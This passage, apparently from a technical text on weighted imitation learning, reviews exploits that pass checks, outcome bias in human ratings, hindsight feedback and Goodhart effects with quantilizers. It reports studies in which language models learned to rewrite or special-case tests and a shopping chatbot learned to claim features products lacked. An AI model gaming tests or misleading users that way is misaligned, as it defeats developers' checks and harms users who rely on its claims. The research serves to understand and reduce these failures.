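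The stricter checks are sometimes wrong too. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference patch, and corrected them. Leaving these tasks out lowers the rejected share from 19.8% to 15.2%. In another audit that Wu and colleagues describe, reviewers inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide on the other 51.

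A check can also miss a whole skill. Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, trained voice assistants by rejecting whole runs that failed a set of automatic criteria. This fixed some habits, but a uniform preference for brevity eroded the assistants' ability to use several tools in sequence, where the right behaviour is longer. Language models used as checks can also disagree. In the same study, one judge model scored seven assistants higher when they reasoned during a conversation, while a judge from another model family scored all seven lower.

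### Exploits learned from filtered data

An exploit passes a check without solving the task, for example by rewriting the tests. Repeated filtering removes ordinary wrong solutions but not exploits. Suppose 10% of attempts are right, 2% are exploits that always pass, and 88% are ordinary errors. Suppose also that the check passes 95% of right attempts and 5% of ordinary errors, and that each new model reproduces the mixture it trained on. After two rounds of filtering, ordinary errors fall to about 2% of the passing attempts, while exploits rise to about 18%.

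| Round of filtering | Right | Exploits | Ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| After one | 60% | 13% | 28% |
| After two | 80% | 18% | 2% |

As with the wrongly labelled shirt folds, systematic errors don't fade the way random ones do. The exploit passes the check slightly more often than the right solution, so further rounds slowly shift the model towards the exploit.

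*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests how exploits spread in a simple number game. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both files, so it can also pass by changing the problem or rewriting the test. An exact calculation shows whether it solved the original problem.

The training examples came from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Keeping only solutions that passed left 15,599 examples, of which 1.2% were exploits. Right after training on these examples, the models almost never exploited the test. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them further with reinforcement learning, rewarding every pass. Exploitation rates peaked at 80–90% for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

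Imitating data that contained exploits made models more likely to exploit the flawed test during reinforcement learning. Six of the eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning under the same test didn't learn to exploit it and got better at the actual task. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the imitation data for Qwen2.5-7B, exploitation stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems, the best result of any condition they compared. With the exploits left in, a developer who tested the model only after imitation would have missed the danger.

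Susceptibility varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B's exploitation rate stayed near zero even after training on the contaminated set. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were exploits, and at about 45–52% when 10% or 20% were. A small Llama model reached about 80% at every contamination level, and got there faster when there were more exploits.

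The behavior carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems where the model was given some of the tests. For a coding version of Qwen2.5, the share of passing solutions that contained exploit-like code rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterwards. Another language model classified the solutions, and its labels had moderate to substantial agreement with those of human annotators.

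### Exploitation from exploit-free examples

Removing every exploit from the kept solutions may not be enough if the training data includes the reasoning that led to those solutions. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems that each included one incorrect test. An exploit was code that gave a special answer just to pass a test. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and it special-cased 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checked by a language model and by hand, and trained the model on them without the instruction to pass the tests.

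On new problems of the same kind, the trained model exploited the tests more often than it had before training. Training on the same solutions with the original instruction lowered the rate, as expected. The written reasoning probably caused the increase. Half of the kept solutions mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, although the final code was honest. Trained without the instruction, the model learned to consider the tests unprompted.

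The effect also depended on how often the model exploited tests before training. The same data raised the rate in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. All of these models still exploited tests more often than they did after training with the instruction in place. The final dataset had only 146 examples. The researchers also didn't train on the answers without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation more directly. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models exploit tests, since it depends on changing the prompt between generating the data and training on it.

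### Agreement and stricter filters

Agreement among samples can screen out guesses. Suppose a developer keeps solutions to a four-option question only if at least 8 of 16 attempts reach the right answer. A model that guesses at random has a 99% chance of at least one right answer but only a 2.7% chance of at least eight. However, the rule is just as likely to reject a problem that the model solves by sound reasoning 25% of the time, so it discards many of the hard problems from which the model could learn most.

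When there is no reference answer, the developer can keep the model's most common answer instead. This works best when wrong answers differ from one another. Deng and colleagues found that wrong answers usually become more varied as problems get harder. On some problems, though, their model failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time, so keeping the most common answer would select the mistake.

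Additional tests can remove more wrong patches, but they also reject correct ones. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which 47.8% of the patches left after filtering with model-written tests passed the benchmark's own tests, but the filter had discarded four-fifths of the patches that would have passed. A filter based on how much a patch changed the program's behaviour did better on an older sample of 139 patches. It kept all 29 correct patches and removed 62 of the 110 wrong ones, which lowered the wrong share from 79% to 62%. But it rejected 8% of a set of patches written by the software's developers.

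An exact check for exploits in the training set is worth running if one exists, because the developer needs to run it only once. If none exists, a program can compare files before and after each attempt to detect changes to the tests. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for detected exploits during reinforcement learning, which brought exploitation below 20% in the number game while the model continued to improve at solving the problems.

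### Marking single steps

Rejecting a whole run also discards its good steps. Step Rejection Fine-Tuning uses a language model as a critic to label every step of a failed run. Training omits the loss on harmful steps but keeps them in the model's context, so the model can learn how the agent recovered from a mistake without learning to make it. All steps in successful runs keep a weight of 1.

Slinko and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs by a stronger model, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

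| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| Successful and failed runs, no filter | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only | 30.9% |
| Successful runs, and failed runs without harmful steps | 32.2% |
| Both kinds of run without harmful steps | 29.4% |

Ordinary rejection sampling gains 2.4 points over the unfiltered mixture and step marking gains 3.7, a difference of 1.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). Changing the random seed alone could change the result by about 1.1 points. A comparison on only failed runs, repeated over several training runs, gives firmer support for step marking. Removing the harmful steps raised the average from 28.5% to 29.7%.

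On 444 steps that people had labelled, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it marked as harmful were not harmful. This may explain why also removing its marked steps from successful runs lowered the score to 29.4%, since many of those steps were probably useful. The benchmark's tests also pass many wrong patches, so part of a 1.3-point gain could come from getting better at passing weak tests.

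### When some wrong solutions are tolerable

In the same experiment, training only on failed runs, which a success check would reject, raised the score from 7% to about 28%, within 3 points of training on successful runs. The failed runs came from a stronger model and most of their steps were sound, so the weaker model could still learn from them how to search files, edit code and run tests. A model has less to gain from copying its own failed runs.

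Wrong solutions can help if the training data mark them as wrong. Deng and colleagues placed selected wrong attempts before a correct solution, with a short prompt to reconsider after each one. This raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by about 3 points for one model and 2 for another, compared with training on the correct solutions alone, each with 100,000 training examples. The method still relies on the check to choose the final solution, so a false pass would train the model to revise its attempts into a wrong solution.

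## Outcome bias in human judgments and in the labels people give

When no program can check a demonstration, developers can ask people to rate it. A person can judge how well the demonstrator acted, not just how the run ended. But people tend to rate the same decision higher when it happens to turn out well, so their ratings can reflect some of the same luck as a recorded return.

### When an outcome is evidence about a decision

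Outcome bias means rating a decision by how it turned out, despite knowing everything the decider knew. Someone who accepts a bet at very good odds has decided well, even if they lose.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, explain when it is reasonable to consider the outcome in judging a decision. If the decider may have known something the rater doesn't, the outcome is indirect evidence of that knowledge. For example, a surgeon who operates against the usual odds may have seen something encouraging in a scan, and a good result makes this more likely. If the rater has all the facts the decider had, the outcome adds no information about the quality of the decision.

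In the shirt-folding example, firm pinches hold 80% of the time and quick ones, which are equally common, hold 40%. A rater who can't see which pinch the demonstrator used can reasonably take the outcome into account. The chance that the pinch was firm is 67% after a success and 25% after a failure, so the rater should estimate the chosen pinch's success rate at 67% after a success and 50% after a failure. A rater who can see the pinch should give the same rating in both cases.

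Hindsight bias affects how likely an outcome seems to have been, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) explains, while outcome bias affects how good the decision seems. A rater who thinks anyone could have seen a slip coming may be showing hindsight bias. If the rater accepts that the slip had only a 10% chance but still marks the grip down because of it, that is outcome bias. The two can occur together, so an experiment on outcome bias has to tell participants the probabilities.

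Outcome bias matters when a label is meant to judge the action, but some labels are supposed to depend on the outcome. If a developer asks whether the robot folded the shirt, the rater should look at the shirt. The answer may reflect luck, but it isn't biased.

### Baron and Hershey's experiments

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments with students. In the first, 20 undergraduates read 15 medical cases. One case described a 55-year-old man with chest pain who could have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

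The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the thinking behind the decision. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

| Experiment | Participants | Decisions | Average effect of a better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Surgery and medical tests | 0.70 on a scale from −3 to 3 |
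| 2 | 41 | Surgery and medical tests | 3.5 to 5.0 on a scale from −30 to 30, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Bets for money | 9.9 on the same scale |
| 4 | 29 | Surgery and medical tests | 2.9 on the same scale, and 3.4 on a 100-point scale of the physician's competence |
| 5 | 111 | Bets on cards | Greater willingness to let the same person choose again |

The bets make it harder to argue that participants suspected hidden facts, because participants knew that a fair roulette wheel settled each bet and that the decider had no extra information. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his decision to take the chance 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their ratings also depended on the result of a bet he had turned down. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

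In the first four experiments, each participant saw the same decision with both outcomes, which may have suggested that the outcome was relevant. The fifth experiment avoided this by showing each participant only one outcome. Each participant imagined that another student had made two card bets on behalf of the two of them, and had either won both bets or lost both. Of the 56 participants who read about wins, 18 became more willing to let that student choose again and 1 became less willing. Of the 55 who read about losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

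For half of these participants, the losing student had made the better decisions. Each student first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a loss, because the loss suggested that the unknown deck had few winning cards. After a win, staying made more sense, but participants still preferred the student who had won.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated successes higher. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, yet their ratings favoured successes by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

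A good outcome may draw attention to the arguments for a decision, and a bad one to the arguments against it. Baron and Hershey found some evidence of this for physicians' decisions about surgery but not for patients' decisions or for medical tests. Some participants also treated luck as a lasting trait of the decision maker.

### The 2023 replication

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered their main hypotheses and analyses. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare the success with the failure or repeat an earlier rating. Participants also had to correctly answer questions about the case, including its 8% risk, before rating the decision.

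| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Cohen's d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The effects in 1988 were 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing them directly because the designs differ. They tested only one scenario, so the size of the effect may be different for other decisions.

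Their participants disagreed with the 1988 students about whether outcomes should count. Only 44 said they should not. These 44 still rated the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, an effect of 0.64 with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.08. For most of the others, the bias was consistent with what they thought a rating should measure. A developer can't assume that raters will try to ignore the outcome unless the instructions ask them to.

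*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a similar case. Participants gave the decision an average rating of 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after the patient's death, and a later round of the survey gave similar results. The version in which the patient died appears to have used a 2% risk of death instead of 8%. If so, participants gave the better decision the lower rating.

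### Luck in professional sport

Survey participants have little reason to think hard about a made-up patient, whereas professional coaches have strong reasons to judge performance correctly. In sport, nearly identical performances sometimes lead to different results by chance.

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied when NBA basketball coaches changed their starting line-up, comparing teams that had just won narrowly with teams that had just lost narrowly. Winning or losing by one point reveals almost nothing about a team's quality. Price explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that both groups won nearly the same share of their previous five games and of their next five.

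Coaches still changed the line-up after about a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, according to *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, a summary from BYU, the economists' university. Price puts the increase at 17%, less than those fractions imply. Both accounts describe a sudden change in behaviour between narrow wins and narrow losses. The economists' model suggests that overreacting leads to about one extra loss per team each season.

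They also isolated luck by looking at the opponents' free throws, which a coach can hardly influence. When the opponents scored 80% of them instead of 70%, the coach was only about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. Betting odds before the game barely predicted which team would be luckier with free throws, so this luck was not a sign of team quality.

Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same pattern again in the NBA, and in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football. They report that it has weakened over time. In all these studies, coaches were reacting to their own team's result. The coaches may also have changed the line-up to satisfy owners or fans, so the data don't show exactly how they judged their earlier decisions.

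Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied how observers rated footballers whose shots hit the goal frame. According to their summary in The Conversation, 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 bounced away. They matched each goal with a miss taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot. The players in the two groups showed no visible difference in skill or performance.

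Players whose shots went in got much higher match ratings from journalists and more playing time in the next match. Fans also rated them higher, and the effect was larger for players who were not yet established, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019).

A journalist's rating is weaker evidence of bias than playing time, because a goal helps the team however it happens and a match rating may reasonably include that. A coach choosing the next team needs to predict performance, and Gauriot and Page found that the lucky scorers' next performance did not justify the extra playing time. In experiments, Hong and Henrich (2026, *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*) also found that people credit too much of a result to skill or effort and too little to chance.

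### From a biased rating to a biased policy

A simple model shows how outcome bias affects weighted imitation. Let Q be the average return of an action and R the return that the rater saw in one run. The rating is

(1 − w) · Q + w · R,

where w is the share of the rating that comes from the outcome. At w = 0, the rater judges only the decision. At w = 1, the rating is just the recorded return.

In the steady-or-gamble example, the steady action's return never varies, so its rating is 0.6 whatever w is. A winning gamble gets a rating of 0.3 + 0.7w and a losing one gets 0.3 − 0.3w. The table shows the policy's value under three ways of using these ratings. Plain cloning would earn 0.45.

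| Outcome share w | Rating of a winning gamble | Rating of a losing gamble | Value, top 15% kept | Value, weight exp(rating/0.2) | Value, weight proportional to rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

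A strict filter works perfectly until w reaches 0.43. Above that, every winning gamble outranks every steady action, and the policy learns only to gamble. With exponential weights, the policy's value falls gradually as w rises, and even a rater with w = 0.5 gives better weights than the recorded returns do. With proportional weights, the bias does no harm because wins and losses cancel out, as they do for recorded returns.

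The w at which the filter starts to favor winning gambles depends on how far apart the two actions' average returns are. If the gamble won 55% of the time, a w of about 0.11 would be enough to rank winning gambles above the steady action. The mistake would also do less harm, since gambling would earn 0.55 on average instead of 0.60.

The experiments don't give a value for w, because participants' ratings aren't on the same scale as returns. But we can use the ratings to compare the effects of the decision and the outcome. In one of Baron and Hershey's bets, a man could take $100 or an even chance of $200. Participants rated taking the sure money about 18 points above taking the bet. Winning the bet instead of losing it raised the rating by about 12 points. The outcome therefore had about two-thirds as much effect as the choice, and participants still rated a winning bet below the sure money.

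Proportional weights are safe only if raters reward good luck as much as they punish bad luck. Aiyer and colleagues note that neither their study nor the original included a group that saw no outcome, so the results don't show which effect is larger. Suppose a risky action returns 1 in 65% of runs and 0 in the rest, and raters give it the correct 0.65 after a success but only 0.35 after a failure. Its average rating falls to about 0.55, below the steady action's 0.6, so even proportional weights favour the worse action. A robot trained on these ratings would learn to avoid risks that are worth taking.

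### Why more raters do not help

If raters all see the same outcome and react to it in the same way, they share an outcome bias, so averaging their ratings does not remove it.

Suppose w is 0.5. A winning gamble then has an average rating of 0.65, and a steady action has an average rating of 0.60. Each rater also makes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Raters per demonstration | Chance that a winning gamble scores above a steady action |
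|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 96% |

Random errors often hide the bias when there is only one rater, but 100 raters will almost certainly produce the wrong ranking. High agreement between raters is therefore no evidence that they judged the decision rather than the outcome.

New ratings have the same problem, because raters who watch the same recording see the same lucky result. If raters differ in how strongly they react to outcomes, averaging their ratings would give a typical w, not zero.

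### Evidence from ratings of machines

The experiments and sports studies measured how people judge other people, or how coaches respond to their own results. None measured outcome bias in labels used to train robots, driving systems, medical systems or language models, so the size of the effect in such labels is uncertain.

The closest evidence on robots is indirect. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) reanalysed two studies in which a simulated robot gave people safety recommendations during a search. After controlling for how often people followed the advice, it found that those who more often chose correctly whether to follow it also rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity higher. This correlation fits outcome bias, but people who chose well may have understood the robot better.

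Bad outcomes may even have the opposite effect on how people judge robots. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) gave participants short stories in which a person, a company or a robot made a decision that did or did not cause harm. Harm tended to increase blame for people and companies, at least when they had not known of the risk, but it reduced blame for robots. Blame is not the same as decision quality, so the finding is of little use for estimating the size of outcome bias in labels. It does make it unsafe to assume that results about human decision-makers apply unchanged to machines.

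A shared bias can pass from raters to a trained policy. *The Ethical Decision Head (2026)* trained a driving policy on the preferences of two raters. The raters showed omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than the same harm from not acting, and this bias carried over to the policy. Omission bias is a different error from outcome bias, and a study with only two raters can't show how common it would be in a larger group.

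Outcome bias can enter labels when annotators score whole episodes, as they are asked to do for π0.7, because they have seen the result. Letting the result influence the score is appropriate if the score should reflect how well the task went, but if it should identify good technique, a lucky recovery could raise it and an unlucky slip could lower it.

### Hiding, delaying and repeating outcomes

Telling raters to ignore the outcome is the easiest remedy, but it is probably not enough. Baron and Hershey asked participants to judge the thinking behind each decision, and even those who agreed that outcomes were irrelevant showed the bias.

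Hiding the outcome from raters removes its influence on their labels. A developer could end a robot video just after the pinch, before it shows whether the cloth holds or slips. If raters can tell a firm pinch from a quick one and know which is better, the learner can copy only firm pinches and succeed 80% of the time.

Hiding the outcome makes the labels worse, however, if the pinches look the same on video and only the robot's force sensor records the difference. Raters who don't see the outcome then have to give every attempt the same score, and the learner succeeds 60% of the time, as with plain cloning. Copying the attempts that held would raise this to 67%, because the outcome contains information about the action that the video doesn't show.

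Having a rater judge a video before seeing the outcome, and again afterward, shows how much the outcome changed the rater's mind. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes the same design in studies of outcome bias. The developer can train on the first rating and examine large changes separately. A change may be a reaction to luck, or the rater may have noticed something in the result that was hard to see earlier. Rating twice takes more of the rater's time, and the rater must not be able to skip ahead in the video.

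Drawing raters' attention to the decider's reasoning may also reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which doing this before the rating reduced the bias. A robot operator could record the reason for a choice during the demonstration, so that a rater could consider it before seeing the result.

Showing raters several outcomes of the same decision can also reduce misranking. With w = 0.5, a rater who sees one result ranks a gamble above a steady action if the gamble wins, which happens 30% of the time. A rater who sees three independent results and responds to their average makes this mistake only if all three are wins, which happens 2.7% of the time. Even a rater who looks only at outcomes (w = 1) misranks the gamble 1.1% of the time after seeing ten results, compared with 30% after seeing one.

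This works best in a simulator that can restart from the same state. With a real robot, the cloth never lies exactly the same way twice, so the developer would have to group similar attempts. Raters may also fail to average what they see. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, participants saw both outcomes of each decision, far apart in the list. They rated the two versions equally in 46% of pairs, often because they remembered their earlier answer, but favoured the success in 44% and the failure in 9%.

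### When raters judge better with hindsight

Raters who don't see the outcome have to guess it, and the system they are rating can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that raters prefer. They argue that rating a conversation as soon as it ends rewards the model for raising false hopes.

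Their main test used a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot has a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask it about them. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature. If the product has it, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best choice scores 1.

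For training, a large language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. In one version it chose before learning whether the purchase met its needs, and in the other it chose after. When one of the smaller models was trained on immediate feedback, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71, because the chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With feedback after the outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

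Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their requirement. Those who had bought something could then keep or return it.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
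| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally. Immediate ratings therefore gave no sign that one of them was misleading its users.

This doesn't conflict with Baron and Hershey's results, because the raters were in different positions. The students knew everything the physician knew, so a patient's death reflected only bad luck. The chatbot, however, knew product features that the shoppers didn't. Whether the television had 8K resolution was not a matter of chance, so the discovery that it lacked the feature exposed a false statement.

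People who see the outcome of a choice can still miss important facts. A buyer, for example, learns about the product they bought but not about the others. In one case, a chatbot trained on this partial hindsight told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. The customer got the racks they needed, so they had no reason to complain.

Liang and colleagues had a language model predict what would happen after the purchase instead of waiting for real outcomes. The model did not use the chatbot's claims as evidence about the product. Its predictions could be wrong, but the chatbot could not improve its rating by distorting them. True utility was 0.18 when a larger model simulated the outcomes and 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated them itself.

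They also proved that, as raters see further into the future, their preferences approach those of someone who sees all the consequences. The theorem assumes that raters prefer whichever conversation led to the better result, apart from random errors, so it doesn't separate good advice from good luck. If 5% of suitable televisions arrived broken, raters with hindsight would count those failures against an honest chatbot.

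A developer could reduce that problem by showing raters the facts the chatbot had at the time, such as the full table of features, but not the delivery result. When those facts aren't available, simulation makes it easy to generate many outcomes for the same advice. A rater who saw 20 simulated deliveries, one with a broken television, could recognise the breakage as a rare accident and still notice if all 20 televisions lacked the promised feature.

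## Goodhart effects in choosing which human behaviour to copy

A common argument for imitation learning is that it is safe. A program that copies people should do the kinds of things people do, whereas a program that maximises a reward may do something nobody intended. Weighted imitation keeps only part of this protection. The actions still come from people, but a score determines which people and which moments the program copies.

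### The argument from human behaviour

The argument has three premises:

1. People seldom do serious harm while performing the task.
2. The learner does only things that people do.
3. The learner does each of them about as often as people do.

If all three are true, the learner seldom does serious harm either.

Nothing in reward maximisation keeps an agent within human behaviour. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by steering in a small circle to hit the same boost again and again, never finishing the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve to walk fast instead grew large legs and fell over.

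Weighting changes how often a policy copies each human action, but every action is still one that a person took. Suppose a company records 10,000 delivery drives, and in 10 of them the driver skips the safety checks at junctions. A policy trained by plain cloning would skip the checks in about one in 1,000 drives. If those 10 drives are the fastest because the drivers skipped the checks, and the company copies only the 10 fastest, the policy will skip the checks every time.

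### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation breaking the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four kinds. In the delivery example, the goal is good driving and the proxy is a short journey time.

Regressional Goodhart is the tendency of examples selected on a noisy score to be worse than their scores imply. For example, the fastest drives include many that had green lights and light traffic, so their times overstate the drivers' skill.

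In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and quality changes at extreme values. Across most drives, a short time reflects a good route and smooth driving, but among the fastest few it reflects skipped checks. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. A developer may have fitted too simple a relationship to ordinary data, such as a straight line where quality levels off and then falls. Or a different process may apply at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

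Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a quality signal and thereby changes its relationship to quality. Experienced drivers may brake late because they spot hazards early, which makes late braking a sign of a good recording. If a company then tells all its drivers to brake late, the novices will do so without spotting hazards any earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Keeping only long answers could still raise the average quality of a training set, but the model may learn to write long answers without learning to make them informative.

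Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. If drivers earn a bonus for each recording the company selects, and they learn that it selects them by journey time, some will start skipping checks. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Even without a bonus, a navigation firm that wants the policy to prefer its routes could submit only the drives on those routes that met little traffic.

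A developer who filters driving recordings made before anyone knew the metric faces only regressional and extremal Goodhart effects, because filtering doesn't change how people drove. Paying drivers by the metric, or coaching them to improve it, adds causal and adversarial effects.

A mild filter may reveal none of the serious problems. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), as optimisation gets stronger, regressional Goodhart effects tend to appear first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. People who intend to game a metric also have a reason to wait until testing is over.

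### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a selection rule that limits Goodhart effects. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks actions from a trusted distribution, such as the actions people would take, by a proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. It imitates people at q = 1 and moves towards always picking the highest-scoring human action as q approaches 0.

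Carey applies quantilization to demonstrations by ranking them on a proxy and cloning the top fraction q. This is top-percentile filtering, so the bound on a quantilizer's cost also applies to a filtered clone that reproduces the selected behaviour exactly.

The derivation takes two steps. Let D(a) be the probability of an action, or of a whole drive, under the trusted distribution. The kept actions have a total probability of q, so dividing by q makes their probabilities add up to 1. The new probability Q(a) is D(a)/q for the kept actions and 0 for the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let c(a) be a cost that the proxy misses and that is never negative. Multiplying each probability by its cost and adding up gives

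Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The expected cost is at most 1/q times the cost under the trusted distribution. For a harmful act that occurs once in 1,000 drives, the limits are:

| Drives kept | Number kept | Largest possible share with skipped checks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Top 10% (q = 0.1) | 1,000 | 1% |
| Top 1% (q = 0.01) | 100 | 10% |
| Top 0.1% (q = 0.001) | 10 | 100% |

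The worst case occurs when all ten harmful drives are among the fastest. If skipping checks were unrelated to speed, the share would stay near 0.1% in every row.

A stricter filter raises the proxy score and can also raise the hidden harm. Suppose the drives' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and each drive with skipped checks does 500 points of harm that the score leaves out. If one drive in 1,000 skips checks, the hidden harm averages 0.5 points over all drives.

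| Drives kept | Average score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.0 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Top 50% | 58.0 | 1 | 57.0 |
| Top 10% | 67.5 | 5 | 62.5 |
| Top 5% | 70.6 | 10 | 60.6 |
| Top 1% | 76.7 | 50 | 26.7 |

The guaranteed value peaks when the system copies about the top 10% of behaviour, but the developer sees only the average score, which keeps rising as selection gets stricter. *Embedded Agency* compares the strictness setting to a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

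Taylor also proved that if a developer knows only the average hidden cost under the trusted distribution, no other rule gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. A rule that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under that distribution could do worse, because the whole hidden cost might fall on that action.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar result for a program that can move to any state and stay there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a few states display a false reward. A program that picks the state with the highest displayed reward might get a true reward of 0. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, a program that picks at random among those displaying at least 0.97 gets, on average, at most about 0.06 less true reward per step than it would in the best state. The proof assumes that high-reward states are reasonably common.

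### Where the bound fails

The trusted behaviour has to be safe already. If drivers skipped checks in 5% of drives, the limit would be 50% at q = 0.1, and at q = 0.01 there would be no useful limit. A clean dataset is weak evidence of a low rate, because an act that occurs once in 1,000 drives has a 61% chance of being absent from 500 recordings. Carey adds that the trained network only approximates the selected behaviour. If it does something that no driver would do, the limit doesn't cover that action.

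A low average harm is also not enough if it results from hidden benefits offsetting hidden harms. Suppose 90% of drivers stop for waiting pedestrians, an unscored benefit of 1 point, and the other 10% drive on, an unscored harm of 9 points. The hidden effects average zero. But drivers who don't stop are faster, so they may make up the entire top 10%, whose average hidden effect would then be −9. Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to cases like this one if the hidden benefits have a known maximum. If hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

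The derivation also assumes that the cost c(a) is the same before and after selection. One driver who takes a short cut through a quiet street does little harm, but a thousand vans running the same policy would block it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that tests can miss such effects because deploying an algorithm may change its environment. The trusted distribution can also shift. If drivers who learn the metric start skipping checks in 5% of drives instead of 0.1%, a limit based on the old recordings is 50 times too low.

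Repeated selection weakens the bound quickly. Suppose a junction requires three checks, and drivers skip each one 10% of the time, independently of the others, so they skip all three once in 1,000 times. A filter that keeps the fastest 10% of whole drives can raise that rate to at most 1%. But if the filter keeps the fastest 10% of actions at each check separately, and skipping is always fastest, the policy skips all three every time. In general, n separate selections that each keep a fraction q can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to (1/q)ⁿ, compared with 1/q for a single selection. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

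The effect also multiplies across training rounds. If the company keeps the top 10% of drives, trains a policy on them, records that policy's drives and filters them again, three rounds can make a harmful drive 1,000 times as likely. Using fresh human recordings for each round avoids this, as long as the drivers' behaviour hasn't changed.

### Percentile, temperature and q

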